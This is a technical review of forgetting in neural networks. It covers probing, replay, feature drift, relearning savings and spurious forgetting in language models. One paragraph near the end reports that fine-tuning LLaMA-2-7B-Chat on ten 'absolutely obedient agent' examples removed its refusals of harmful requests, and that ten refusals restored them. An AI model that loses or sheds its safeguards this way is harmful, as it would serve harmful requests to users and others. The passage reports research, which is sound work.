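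Adding classes lowers accuracy even if the features stay the same. As a rough illustration, suppose each wrong class has a 0.3% chance of outscoring the correct one, independently of the others. Accuracy is then 0.997⁹, or 97%, with ten classes and 0.997⁹⁹, or 74%, with 100.

Some of those extra errors come from pairs of classes that the network never had to distinguish. A network that learns wolves in one task and huskies in another can solve both tasks without any feature that separates the two animals. When a probe later has to choose among all the classes, it will confuse wolves with huskies, although the network has not forgotten anything. Based on their 2026 experiments on separate portions of data, Hess and colleagues argue that each portion lets the network rely on simple shortcuts that work only for that portion, so it never learns the features that would work for all of them.

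Sampling noise raises measured accuracy as often as it lowers it, but researchers bias the estimate toward a fall when they report the worst result. Suppose accuracy has not changed on any of ten old tasks, and each measured difference has a standard error of 1.8 points. The largest measured fall will still average about 2.8 points. Comparing the fall with a control adds the control's noise. Braun found this when he tested for benchmark contamination by subtracting an estimated baseline from each probe result. One p-value was 0.0075 when he treated the baseline as exact, and 0.0745 when he allowed for its uncertainty.

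The network may also have lost features that the old task never supplied. Suppose a probe scores 70% before the network trains on the old task, 75% just after, and 60% at the end of the sequence. Accuracy fell by 15 points, three times the original gain, so relative forgetting would be 300%. But if a network that skipped the old task scores 55% at the end, the first network still has its full 5-point advantage. Later training removed general features from both networks and left the old task's contribution intact.

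Finally, a fall in accuracy at the last hidden layer does not mean that earlier layers have lost the information. In the experiment by Trivedi and Melwani, a probe on the third of the network's four blocks scored 60.5% just after the first task and 60.3% at the end, when it was 13.5 points more accurate than a probe on the last hidden layer. The fall was therefore confined to the last block. The third block may still not have retained anything specific to the first task, since other images could have taught it the same features.

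### Misalignment, fading and overlap

Masip and colleagues describe in more detail how features can become harder to read. They write a layer's activations for an input x as

a(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) φᵢ

where φᵢ is the direction that encodes concept i, such as "yellow", and fᵢ(x) measures how strongly the concept is present in the input. Training can turn a direction without making it less distinct, which misaligns only the readout. *Overlap* grows when a direction turns towards others, and *fading* occurs when it becomes shorter.

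Masip and colleagues measure how distinctly a layer encodes a concept by its *allocated capacity*:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

A direction has a capacity of 1 if it is at right angles to all the others. Two directions of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. If the first shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5 and the second's rises to 0.94. If the two were at right angles, halving the first would leave both capacities at 1.

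A later layer can sometimes repair lost capacity, although they regard the damage as permanent. In the example, the two directions are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87). A readout with the weights (1, −0.58) gives 1 for the first concept and zero for the second, so it recovers the first concept exactly despite the overlap. Such a readout exists whenever a concept's direction is not a linear combination of the others. Overlap causes loss that cannot be repaired when a layer encodes more concepts than it has dimensions, or when noise hides the differences between them.

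Masip and colleagues used a crowded layer of this kind in their main experiments. A small artificial network had to store 80 concepts in 20 activations and learn five tasks in turn. The table gives the average loss of accuracy on old tasks, as a share of the accuracy just after the network learned each one.

| How the tasks used the concepts | Loss at the output | Loss with a refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
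| Half shared, with partly matching roles | 26% | 12% |
| All shared, with the same roles | 21% | Near zero |
| All shared, with opposite roles | 33% | 16% |

When the concepts had the same roles, their directions grew longer, and the old readouts misread them only because of the change in scale. When the roles were opposite, probe accuracy fell by 16% even though the directions grew 44% longer and their capacity increased, so fading and lost capacity cannot explain the fall. Masip and colleagues suggest that training rearranged the concepts so that they interfered with each other in new ways, without necessarily erasing the old knowledge.

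They then studied a small vision transformer that learned CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes. They used a *crosscoder* to follow concepts from one checkpoint to the next. This network learns one list of concepts shared by several checkpoints, and a direction for each concept at each checkpoint. When every task had its own head, the directions that mattered for old tasks became shorter but overlapped little more than before. When all tasks shared one head, overlap was a larger problem than shortening.

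To check whether misalignment was the cause, Masip and colleagues built new heads from the current positions of the old directions, weighted by their original importance. These heads restored accuracy on the first task but hardly helped on the others. Masip and colleagues concluded that fading was the main cause, though they call these results preliminary. This conclusion also rests on a failed repair, since they tried one particular readout and a freshly trained one might have recovered more. Fading alone also need not change a prediction. Halving all the activations halves every weighted sum in the head, so the order of the sums stays the same. Fading lowers accuracy only if other signals, or the head's constants, do not shrink too.

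Wasilewski and colleagues found a similar interaction in a network trained on artificial data while rehearsing old examples. Short, heavily overlapped directions faded most, while overlap affected long ones much less. They measured retention by the change in a direction's length, which does not establish how much accuracy a new readout would lose. *Lost or Hidden?* tested readouts for individual concepts and found that linear classifiers lost more accuracy after plain training or DER++ than after LwF or EWC, a method that resists changes to weights that were important for old tasks.

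### The case for deep forgetting

Lanzillotta and colleagues give the best reasons to take a fall in accuracy after refitting seriously. They measured how *replay*, in which the network rehearses stored images from old tasks, affects deep forgetting (the fall in probe accuracy) and shallow forgetting (the fall in output accuracy). Across several datasets and types of network, a small store of images prevented most of the deep forgetting. Shallow forgetting declined much more slowly as the store grew, and matched deep forgetting only when the network rehearsed nearly all the old data.

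One variant divided CIFAR-100 into four tasks of 25 classes, limited the features to ten numbers and replayed 5% of the old images. The table gives the falls in percentage points.

| Setting | Output accuracy | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New classes, one shared head | 52.3 | 26.2 |
| Same labels in every task, one shared head | 46.4 | 35.1 |
| New classes, a separate head for each task | 18.5 | 14.9 |

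These falls are too large to be sampling noise. The effect of replay also helps narrow down the cause, because rehearsing old images would not prevent a fall that came only from noise or a longer list of classes. But it does not rule out the other causes, since rehearsal also keeps the old clusters compact and their features large. With only ten features for up to 100 classes, a linear probe is also more likely to miss information that a nonlinear probe could use.

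Hess and colleagues found replay less effective when they divided 100 ImageNet classes into four random portions. With about 3% of the old images, probe accuracy generally stayed below that of their ensemble of saved checkpoints, which cannot forget. About 15% was enough to match the ensemble. With 30%, the network closed half of the remaining gap to a network trained on all the data so far. Part of the benefit of replay may come from seeing different data together, so its effect on probe accuracy doesn't measure only how much forgetting it prevents.

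Lanzillotta and colleagues also offer a four-step theory of how old information decays in the late phase of training, after neural collapse.

1. The average features of the current classes, measured from their common centre, span an *active subspace*. With K classes in a shared head, it has K − 1 dimensions.
2. The head's weights lie in this subspace, so changes to the features outside it do not affect the loss. The gradient stops changing the features there.
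3. The average features of old classes have almost no component in the active subspace soon after a new task begins. The same is true of classes that the network has never seen. The average difference between two old classes therefore lies outside the subspace.
4. *Weight decay*, which pulls all the weights slightly towards zero at every step, gradually shrinks the features outside the subspace.

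With learning rate η and weight decay λ, the part outside the subspace shrinks after k steps by the factor

vᵏ = (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

In the main CIFAR-100 experiment, η was 0.1 and λ was 0.0001, so each step removed one part in 100,000. Nine further tasks of 200 passes each take about 142,000 steps. If the theory held throughout, the old-class signal would shrink to 24% of its original size. This estimate is rough because the proof treats the features as approximately proportional to the weights, which is not accurate for a deep network.

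To relate this decay to accuracy, they use a *signal-to-noise ratio*, the squared distance between two class means divided by the total variance of both classes. For old classes without replay, it is proportional to

1 / (β / v²ᵏ + 1)

where β is the squared length of the current classes' centred means. The ratio falls as weight decay shrinks the old signal, and also if β grows. Weight decay has a second, opposite effect, because it keeps β from growing too large.

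The signal-to-noise ratio can fall without the old classes becoming less separable. In the theory, the distance between the class means and the scatter around them shrink by the same factor outside the active subspace. Suppose two old classes have means 2 apart in one direction outside the subspace, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in that direction, and both classes also vary inside the subspace with variance 1.

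| | Before | After shrinking to 24% |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the means | 2 | 0.48 |
| Standard deviation in the same direction | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 1.6 | 0.11 |
| Best linear accuracy | 97.7% | 97.7% |

A linear classifier can ignore the variation inside the subspace and separate the classes as well as before, but the ratio falls because it includes that variation. Lanzillotta and colleagues describe the ratio as a lower bound on separability and note that separability need not vanish.

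The probe used by Lanzillotta and colleagues could still lose accuracy because they kept C at 10 for every checkpoint. Shrinking the features to 24% affects the probe in the same way as reducing C to about 0.6. Some of what they measured as deep forgetting may therefore result from keeping C fixed. Real loss could still occur if other variation in the same directions did not shrink along with the signal. It could also occur early in each new task, before neural collapse, when the gradient can still change the old features in any direction. The theory leaves out this early phase, which they say is probably central to how forgetting begins.

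For replay, they prove that the signal-to-noise ratio does not fall to zero as long as the network keeps training on some old images. In the long run, the ratio is proportional to π²/(1 − π)², where π is between 0 and 1 and grows with the number of stored images. This expression is 1 at π = 0.5 but only 0.012 at π = 0.1, so the theorem guarantees that some separation survives with a small store, but it may be very little. The evidence that small stores work well in practice comes from the experiments.

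### How much a fall should change the odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to express how weak the evidence is. The odds of genuine forgetting after seeing a fall are the earlier odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*:

P(fall, if the loss is genuine) / P(fall, if the change is harmless)

Suppose a fall follows 90% of cases of genuine forgetting and 60% of harmless changes, meaning changes that leave what the network learned from the old task recoverable. The likelihood ratio is then 90/60, or 1.5. If the probability of genuine forgetting was 50% beforehand, a fall raises it only to 1.5/2.5, or 60%.

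The ratio is low because falls are common whether or not the network has forgotten anything. Raising the chance of a fall after genuine loss from 90% to 100% would increase the final probability of loss only to 62.5%, while lowering the chance of a fall without loss from 60% to 10% would increase it to 90%. Researchers therefore gain more from ruling out harmless causes of a fall than from making the readout more sensitive to loss.

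The 90% figure may be too high, because a network can lose what it learned from a task and learn equally useful features from later ones, so its probe accuracy hardly falls. If only 70% of genuine losses produced a fall, a fall would raise the probability of a genuine loss from 50% to 54%.

A network may have forgotten a task even when the fall is only weak evidence of it. Networks trained from random weights without protection against forgetting often lose most of what a task taught them, as the control networks in the 2023 study by Hess and colleagues did. If the probability of forgetting was already 90% for such a network, the fall raises it to 93%. For a pretrained network with a prior probability of 10%, the same fall raises it to only 14%. In both cases, the final probability depends mostly on what was known about the network beforehand.

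### When a fall is stronger evidence

A fall is stronger evidence of forgetting when fewer harmless changes could have caused it. Each row of this table adds a condition to the row before, and the percentages are again invented.

| What the researcher finds | After genuine loss | After a harmless change | Probability, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fall after refitting | 90% | 60% | 60% |
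| A large fall, with careful tuning and the same classes | 85% | 30% | 74% |
| Similar falls with several kinds of readout | 75% | 12% | 86% |
| Scores no better than a never-trained control | 70% | 4% | 95% |

A large fall in accuracy helps mainly to rule out sampling noise. It is less useful for ruling out a poorly fitted probe, since the choice of penalty alone changed accuracy by up to 38.5 points in the comparison by Lehmann and colleagues. In the swap example, nearest-class-mean accuracy fell by 50 points although the feature had lost no information.

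Agreement between readouts is stronger evidence when they have different weaknesses. NCM, linear discriminant analysis and a linear probe all divide the feature space with flat boundaries, so they can all fail on the same nonlinear arrangement of classes. A nearest-neighbour classifier or a small nonlinear network could still separate those classes. Even readouts with different weaknesses don't give independent results, because they use the same features and often the same labelled images. Multiplying their likelihood ratios as if they were independent would overstate the evidence.

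The never-trained control is the most direct comparison, because genuine forgetting means that no readout does better than if the network had never learned the task. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70% and the control scores 50%, the network still has half of its 40-point advantage, so the fall is at most evidence of partial forgetting. If accuracy falls to 50%, the network has no advantage left with this readout, but it might still have one with another.

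## Checks that separate hidden information from lost information

If accuracy on an old task stays low after recalibration, five further checks can help show whether the information is hidden or lost. The table lists them roughly in order of the effort they require. The first four leave the backbone frozen.

| Check | What it needs | If accuracy recovers | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More recalibration data | More labelled images | The first sample was too small for the new readout | Sample size does not explain the fall with this readout |
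| Nonlinear or nearest-neighbour readout | Another fit on the same features | The last layer holds information that a linear head cannot use | These readouts cannot find it either, with this many labels |
| Earlier layers | Features and a probe for each layer | An earlier layer still separates the classes | No tested layer separates them as well as before |
| Linear map from new features to old | The old checkpoint, or its stored features | The features have changed in a roughly linear way | The change is nonlinear, or the information has gone |
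| Brief retraining of the whole network | Several training runs | The weights are a good starting point for relearning | Little in the weights helps, or they are a poor start for any training |

To find out whether recovered information came from the old task, researchers need to run the same check on a never-trained control.

### Larger samples, other readouts and earlier layers

The probe has to be trained on the larger sample at both checkpoints. For example, if a probe trained on 100 images scores 88% at the earlier checkpoint and 70% at the later one, but scores 91% and 87% when trained on 5,000 images, the drop between checkpoints shrinks from 18 points to 4. Most of the original drop therefore came from having too few labels. If both scores had leveled off 18 points apart, more images of the same kind would be unlikely to narrow the gap.

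A nearest-neighbour classifier can separate classes that no flat boundary can. In the earlier example where two feature values swapped places, it would score 100%, because images with the same value always belong to the same class. But it can still do worse than a linear probe, because it gives every feature equal weight and irrelevant variation can outweigh the features that separate the classes. A small neural network can learn to ignore such variation, but it needs more labels. If one of these two readouts fails, the other may still succeed.

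Recovering information from an earlier layer is unsurprising, since the pixels already contain everything the network can know about an image. It is more useful to compare that layer with the same layer of a control network. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with speech recognition networks in *Lost but not erased*. To simulate children who lose their first language after adoption abroad, they trained networks on one language and then switched abruptly to another. After a switch from German to French, accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, about the same as the network's accuracy on shuffled audio (25.4%).

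A further test used probes to identify German speech sounds from each of the 12 layers that process the audio. In the first eight layers, the probes did better on networks that had started with German than on networks trained only on French. In the last four they did no better, so a probe on the final layer alone would have found no sign of the earlier German training.

Networks that had started with English also had an advantage in the first four layers, so part of the trace came from sounds that English and German share. But across six pairs of languages, networks that had started with the tested language outperformed this second control in the first eight layers.

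### A linear map between checkpoints

Gu and colleagues' derivation assumed a matrix A that carries the new features back to the old ones. A researcher who has both checkpoints can estimate this matrix. The first step is to run the old task's training images through both networks, which gives old features z′ᵢ and new features zᵢ for each image. *Least squares* then finds the matrix A and the constant vector c that minimise

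Σᵢ ‖A zᵢ + c − z′ᵢ‖²

If the rows of Z and Z′ hold the new and old features, each with its average subtracted, the solution is

Aᵀ = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ ZᵀZ′

This requires more images than features. Finally, the researcher applies the map to the new features of test images and scores the old head on the result, without changing the head's weights.

A least-squares map can undo more kinds of change than Procrustes alignment, which allows only a rotation, a shift and uniform scaling. It can also undo more than subtracting a common shift, a method researchers use with language models. In the earlier shear example, a least-squares map would restore the old features exactly.

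By the same derivation, the old head and the map together form a linear classifier on the new features, so they cannot do better than the best linear probe. But a map can test for differences between images of the same class as well as class separation. If it restores those differences too, more of the old arrangement has survived.

The map can also supply structure that the new features lack, because researchers fit it to the old features. Suppose training had gathered the old features of all cats at one point and those of all dogs at another, as in neural collapse. All cats would then share one target z′ᵢ and all dogs another, so fitting the map would amount to fitting a classifier to the labels, and its success would show no more than a linear probe's.

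A small sample makes this problem worse. With 512 features, the map has 262,656 adjustable numbers, so with 500 images it could reproduce their old features perfectly even if the new ones were random. Held-out test images expose this overfitting but not the first problem. A better control is to fit the same map from the features of a network that was never trained on the old task. If the old head then does equally well, its recovered accuracy is not evidence that the original network retained the task.

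### Following individual concepts

Katarzyna Filus and colleagues used such maps in *Lost or Hidden?* to track pieces of information smaller than whole classes. They trained a *sparse autoencoder* on the network's features just after each task. This small network converts a feature vector into a longer list of activations, nearly all of them zero, from which it can approximately reconstruct the original. Each entry in the list tends to respond to one recurring visual pattern, such as penguins or brown, furry objects, and the researchers treat each entry as a concept detector.

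After later training, they applied the same detectors, unchanged, to the same task's images, with and without a linear map back to the old features. A concept counts as active if its activation exceeds its original average on at least 5% of the task's training images. Each concept that was active at first has one of these outcomes, and the last three are provisionally labeled "seemingly deleted".

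| Outcome | Active in the new features | Active after the map | Predictable from the new features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | Yes | Not needed | Not needed |
| Seemingly deleted | No | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |
| Recovered | No | Yes | Not needed |
| Decodable | No | No | Yes |
| Lost | No | No | No |

For the last column, they trained a linear classifier to predict from the new features whether each image had originally activated the concept.

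Filus and colleagues compared four ways of training a ResNet-18: plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), EWC, LwF and DER++. The table gives output accuracy on the first of two CIFAR-10 tasks, along with the general pattern for concepts on CIFAR-10 and on 40 classes of Tiny-ImageNet.

| Method | Accuracy before the second task | Accuracy after it | Concepts seemingly deleted | Predictability of those concepts |
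|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 93.3% | 66.9% | More | Lower |
| EWC | 72.3% | 46.1% | More | Higher |
| DER++ | 93.4% | 85.6% | Fewer | Lower |
| LwF | 91.4% | 90.8% | Fewer | Higher |

EWC lost far more output accuracy than DER++, but the concepts that became inactive were easier to predict from EWC's features than from DER++'s. Output accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much of this finer information survives.

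The linear map reactivated many of the missing concepts. With LwF on Tiny-ImageNet, almost none remained inactive. In a longer sequence of ten tasks, more concepts became inactive as training continued, and the map reactivated many of them at every stage, though fewer with DER++ than with LwF. Part of this recovery may come from the map correcting the scale of the features. If later training shrinks them, a detector's activation can fall below its old average even though the pattern is still there.

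No concept met the definition of lost, but that definition requires an F1 score of exactly zero. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases that the classifier finds, so a single correct positive prediction puts it above zero. If a concept occurs in 10% of images and a classifier guesses by coin toss, 10% of its positive predictions are correct and it finds 50% of the true cases, for an F1 of 0.17. So the result does not show that every concept survived. Filus and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is not absolute and report balanced accuracy as well, which is 50% for guessing.

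They also replaced the linear map with a three-layer neural network, but found no significant gain. The network usually did slightly worse, and in the two cases where it did better, it restored only one to three more concepts. They conclude that the recoverable part of the change is largely linear. But a three-layer network can closely approximate a linear map, so its lower scores suggest that it was harder to fit. The test makes a simple nonlinear change less likely but doesn't rule out a more complicated one.

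The study had no control network trained without the old task. A detector for brown fur could become active again because later tasks also contained furry animals, so the recovered concepts may not be left over from the original training.

### A theory of how far features drift

The error that remains after the best linear map can itself serve as a measure of change. Kim and colleagues define the *representation discrepancy* of a layer as

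D = min_T max_x ‖z′(x) − T z(x)‖

where x ranges over the old task's images and T over all linear maps. D is the largest error on any image once the map has made that largest error as small as possible. If D is zero, a linear probe loses nothing. A large D does not imply that a probe loses accuracy, because a single unusual image can determine it, or the error may lie in directions that do not help to separate the classes.

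Their main result is an upper limit on D:

D ≤ μ c R (ω² + ω) / (ω² + 1)

Here R is the length of the longest old feature vector in the layer. The drift ω is the largest distance that any image's features have moved in the previous layer, divided by the length of the longest old feature vector in that layer. The constants μ and c depend on the network and are at least 1. Kim and colleagues assume that ω grows in proportion to the number of later tasks. The fraction is 0.6 at ω = 0.5 and 1 at ω = 1. It peaks near ω = 2.4 and then falls back towards 1, so the limit rises at first and eventually levels off at μcR.

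Like the measured drops, the limit can level off sooner in later layers and more slowly in wider networks. The proof assumes that, for each layer, a linear map can turn the weight matrix at the later checkpoint into the one at the earlier checkpoint. Such a map always exists when the later checkpoint's matrix is square and invertible, so the assumption can hold even if the two checkpoints have little in common.

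D can never exceed R, whatever the network has forgotten, because setting T to zero turns every new feature vector into zero and leaves an error of at most R. Since μc is at least 1, the level that the theorem's bound approaches is no lower than R, so it does not show that the actual drift levels off or that any information survives.

The experiments, on CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, are better evidence. Across the network's blocks, the final drop in probe accuracy on the first task rose almost linearly with R, the length of the longest feature vector. The drop was also closely related to D. But R grew steadily with depth, so these results don't establish whether larger features cause more forgetting or whether both just increase in later layers.

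### Relearning speed

The savings that Hetherington and Seidenberg found in their arithmetic network can also be expressed as a percentage, as Ebbinghaus did for human memory in 1885. Murre and Dros (2015) give an example in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*. A person who needs 25 repetitions to learn a list, and 20 to relearn it a day later, has saved 5 of the original 25, or 20%. Savings of zero mean that relearning takes as long as learning did.

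Researchers count the training steps a network needs to reach a chosen accuracy. All the weights can change, so this test can reveal information that no readout of the last layer finds.

In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) taught a small network 100 random pairs of binary patterns and then five new pairs, which damaged its memory of the old ones. When they retrained it on only ten of the old pairs, errors on the other 90 at first fell almost as quickly as errors on the ten. Because the pairs were random, the network could not have worked out the other 90 from the ten. They explain that each pair depends on many weights, and that retraining on some pairs pushes all the weights back towards their old values.

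They illustrate this with a network with only two weights, so its state is a point in a plane. The weights that give the right answer for one pair form a line, and the lines for two pairs cross at the solution to both. Suppose later training moves the weights a fixed distance from this crossing in a random direction. Retraining on the first pair moves them straight towards its line. If the lines cross at 60 degrees, this step also brings the weights closer to the second line for two-thirds of the starting points.

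A network can relearn to classify photographs quickly through ordinary learning, because images of the same class resemble each other and features from other tasks help. Suppose a network took 1,000 steps to learn a task from random weights and 300 steps to relearn it at the end of a sequence of tasks. Ebbinghaus's formula gives savings of 70%. But if a network trained on the same sequence without that task can then learn it in 320 steps, the earlier training saved only 20 of 320 steps, or 6%. The same caution applies to the reversible losses that *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* describes as *spurious forgetting*.

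Savings also depend on how often a network has relearned the task. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) reports that relearning a task took less effort with each repetition, and that the last few rounds of training almost eliminated forgetting of the first task.

Plantinga and colleagues included both kinds of control in their speech experiment. Networks that had once learned German reached 70% accuracy on it in 14.3% fewer steps than networks trained only on French, and in 12.8% fewer than networks that had learned English before French. Most of the advantage therefore came from having learned German specifically. The researchers also swapped groups of layers between German-first and French-only networks. Swapping the earliest layers reduced the advantage most, and the probes had also found the clearest trace of German in those layers.

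Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, measured savings for single facts in a small language model. A typical invented fact was that the element of a place called Myrorak is zoridium. A model might learn this quickly because the name, the answer, the sentence format or the question is already familiar. To separate these effects, Zhou gave each of 192 facts three training histories in different copies of the model:

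- One history stated the fact.
- Another used the same name and the same answer, but never together.
- The last gave a wrong answer to the same question.

Further training on other facts then made the model partly forget. With all three random seeds, it relearned facts it had once known faster than facts whose name and answer it had only seen separately. It needed about 0.7 fewer training steps, which is 18% of the nearly four steps that a completely new fact needed. The wrong answer gave no advantage on average, so practice with the question does not seem to explain the effect, although the wrong answer may have slowed relearning. The model still slightly favoured the learned answers before relearning began, but the advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this.

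Relearning tests have given mixed results in unlearning studies. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, networks relearned a removed class sooner than retrained controls after some unlearning methods. Networks treated with SCRUB recovered the class fastest, but their accuracy on the other classes dropped to zero, so their speed is not good evidence that they had retained information about it. Networks treated with Amnesiac did not recover the class within the time limit, although a probe on their features had scored well above the control. Failure to relearn is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

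Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, point out that labelled images can help a classifier build a new region for a class even if little of the old structure remains. They therefore tested recovery without any real images of the class, and compared each network with one retrained without that class. Several unlearning methods left the class recoverable, but only some left it more recoverable than it was in the retrained network.

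### How the check changes the ranking

The choice of check can also change which training method appears to forget least. In *Improving Representational Continuity with Supervised Continued Pretraining*, Sun, Madaan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on a sequence of tasks. They then used 10% of each task's data to adapt the final networks to that task with a nearest-neighbour classifier, a linear probe, and retraining of the whole network. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

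| Training method | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 77.6% | 88.3% | 93.5% |
| UCL, which learns without labels | 82.5% | 88.2% | 87.1% |
| LP-FT, which trains the head before the whole network | 84.0% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| SI, which protects important weights | 85.9% | 90.9% | 91.1% |
| DER, which replays old images and logits | 84.8% | 90.7% | 93.3% |

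SI led plain fine-tuning by 8.2 points with nearest neighbours and by 2.6 with a linear probe, but trailed it by 2.4 after retraining. Sun and colleagues argue that people who use a network will choose whichever adaptation works best, so the result after retraining matters most to them.

The first two columns are more relevant to forgetting, because retraining can teach the network features it had lost. None of the columns shows how much a network kept from its original training, since the study did not include an untrained network as a control. Sun and colleagues also chose the training settings by nearest-neighbour accuracy, and settings chosen for retraining might have given a different order.

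*Same Methods, Different Rankings* (2026) reports that the ranking of standard continual-learning methods also changed substantially with the number of trainable layers. With more trainable layers, the updates were larger and the networks forgot more.

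## Testing language models for hidden facts and skills

Like an image classifier, a language model has a backbone and a linear head, so its outputs can become less accurate while its features still contain the information. Testing for this requires different methods because a language model generates text instead of choosing from a short list of classes.

### What changes from image classifiers

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a feature vector at every token, and its head turns that vector into a logit for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. A fact such as one person's date of birth has no natural class whose features a researcher could average, whereas hundreds of photographs can share the label "dog". Researchers can instead group facts by their answers, for example by putting everyone born in Boston into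 one class. The test set must then contain different people from the probe's training set, or the probe could memorise names.

Answers often span several tokens, and a wrong answer can begin with the correct first token, as when a model writes "New Orleans" instead of "New York". Accuracy on the first token can therefore be higher than accuracy on the whole answer, so a comparison between checkpoints should use the same measure throughout.

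The features also depend on the wording of the prompt and on the token they are read from. To test whether a probe relies only on token position, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* also shuffles the labels, which record whether the model succeeded, among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its success rate, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only those rates. If a probe trained on the real labels does better, it must be using differences between activations at the same position.

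A probe may also pick up the words of the prompt. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares its probes with a classifier that sees only which tokens the prompt contains. It also fits probes to features from the untrained model and to random numbers.

### Spurious forgetting

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *spurious forgetting* for a drop in performance without a loss of the underlying knowledge. In this account, the model still holds the facts but no longer applies them to the task.

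One experiment used invented biographies, each giving six details such as a birthday, a university and an employer. A model first read the biographies of 100,000 people and then learned to answer questions about them. Next it trained on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this new training, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

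To find out whether the facts had survived, Zheng and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout the run, briefly retrained each one on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half, which concerned different facts. Accuracy was close to 100% for the checkpoint taken 150 steps into training on the new people, and 96% for the one taken at the end of that training.

The details were invented, so the model could not have worked out the second half from the first. A model that had never read those biographies would have scored close to zero, which gives the experiment a built-in control. Hinton and Plaut's random pairs of patterns had the same advantage. Lenient scoring does not explain the recovery either, because the 96% counts only complete answers, while the earlier 10% measured accuracy on just the first token.

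The first 150 steps of the new training changed the weights in nearly the same directions as learning to answer the old questions had, which suggests that these steps undid that learning. Freezing the lowest layers during the new training raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. Rehearsing 20% of the old data raised it to 77%.

Zheng and colleagues report a similar recovery for safety training, but their evidence is weaker. They trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a model that refuses harmful requests, on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent. Its safety score, the share of harmful requests that did not produce a harmful answer, fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals brought it back to about 99%. But refusing is one general behaviour, and ten examples might also teach it to a model without earlier safety training. Training such a model on the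 same ten refusals would show how much of the recovery depended on the original training.

### Recall that returns without rehearsal

Vedant Palit and colleagues found in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that a model's recall of old facts can collapse and then partly return while the model trains only on new facts.

A small language model first trained on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. The possible answers to each question were split in half, with one half for each group. For example, everyone in group A lived in a city from one list, and everyone in group B lived in a city from another. The model then trained on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

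Recall of group A first dropped quickly, before the model had learned the new facts. It partly recovered as the model learned them, although no one from group A appeared in training, then declined slowly and did not recover again. Recall of group B changed little at first. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly from the start, without a sudden drop.

Palit and colleagues explain this with a simpler network that stores each fact as a link between a *key*, which stands for the question, and an answer. The key of fact i is

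kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

where μ is a direction that all keys share, eᵢ is a random direction specific to the fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. One weight matrix turns the key into features, h = W₁k. The network then normalises h to a fixed length, and a second matrix turns the result into logits.

When the network trains on n new facts, the features of an old fact a move at the rate

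dhₐ/dt = −(1/n) Σ_b (k_b · kₐ) δ_b ≈ −α δ̄

where δ_b is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of new fact b, and δ̄ is the average of these gradients. The approximation holds because random directions in a large space are nearly at right angles, so any two keys overlap by about α. All the old features therefore move in the same direction. The new answers all lie in one half of the vocabulary, so the average gradient pushes every fact towards that half.

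This *common shift* happens much faster than the learning of individual facts. Each new fact affects its own features with a weight of 1/n, while what the new facts have in common affects all features with a weight of α. In the simulations, α was 0.5 and n was 128, so the common part had 64 times the weight of an individual fact.

The shift hides group A's facts but barely changes their arrangement. For most of these facts, the network ranked the correct answer first among group A's half of the answers, even at the lowest point. Mai and colleagues found the same pattern in image networks whose logits for absent classes had fallen together.

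### What normalisation does

Normalisation first deepens the collapse and later reverses it. Suppose the part of a feature vector that identifies one fact has length 1, and the common shift adds a part at right angles with length 3. Scaling the whole vector from length √10 back to 1 reduces the fact-specific part to 0.32, so the differences between logits that single out this fact shrink by about two-thirds.

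Let s be the length of the shift and σ the length of the fact-specific part of the new facts' features. Palit and colleagues derive

ds/dt = α√d σ(σγ_shared − sγ_own) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

where d is the number of features. The term γ_shared is the extra logit that the shared direction gives the correct new answers, compared with the network's current predictions. The term γ_own is the same quantity for the fact-specific parts. The shift develops as follows.

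1. At first γ_shared is positive, because moving towards the right half of the vocabulary improves the predictions, so s grows.
2. Once the predictions are in the right half, γ_shared is close to zero. The fact-specific parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers, so γ_own is negative. Making these parts smaller reduces the loss, and s keeps growing.
3. When the network has learned the individual new facts, γ_own becomes positive. The shift now weakens correct answers, so training reduces s, and the old facts become readable again.

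Without normalisation, a longer shift does not weaken the fact-specific parts, so training creates no pressure to reverse it. In that version of the network, recall of group A collapsed and did not recover.

Recovery is incomplete because training also moves each old fact slightly in its own direction, depending on which new facts have similar keys. These movements accumulate, which causes the slow decline at the end.

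### Restoring recall in trained models

Palit and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the common shift from the small language model. For each old fact, they calculated how every logit had changed since the start of the new training. They averaged these changes over all group A facts about the same attribute and subtracted the average. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. When they instead kept only the average change, the collapse and recovery returned, though the collapse was shallower than in the real model.

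The correction is a more detailed form of the logit offset. It uses one number for each token in the vocabulary, estimated from many facts, so it cannot supply the answer to any particular question.

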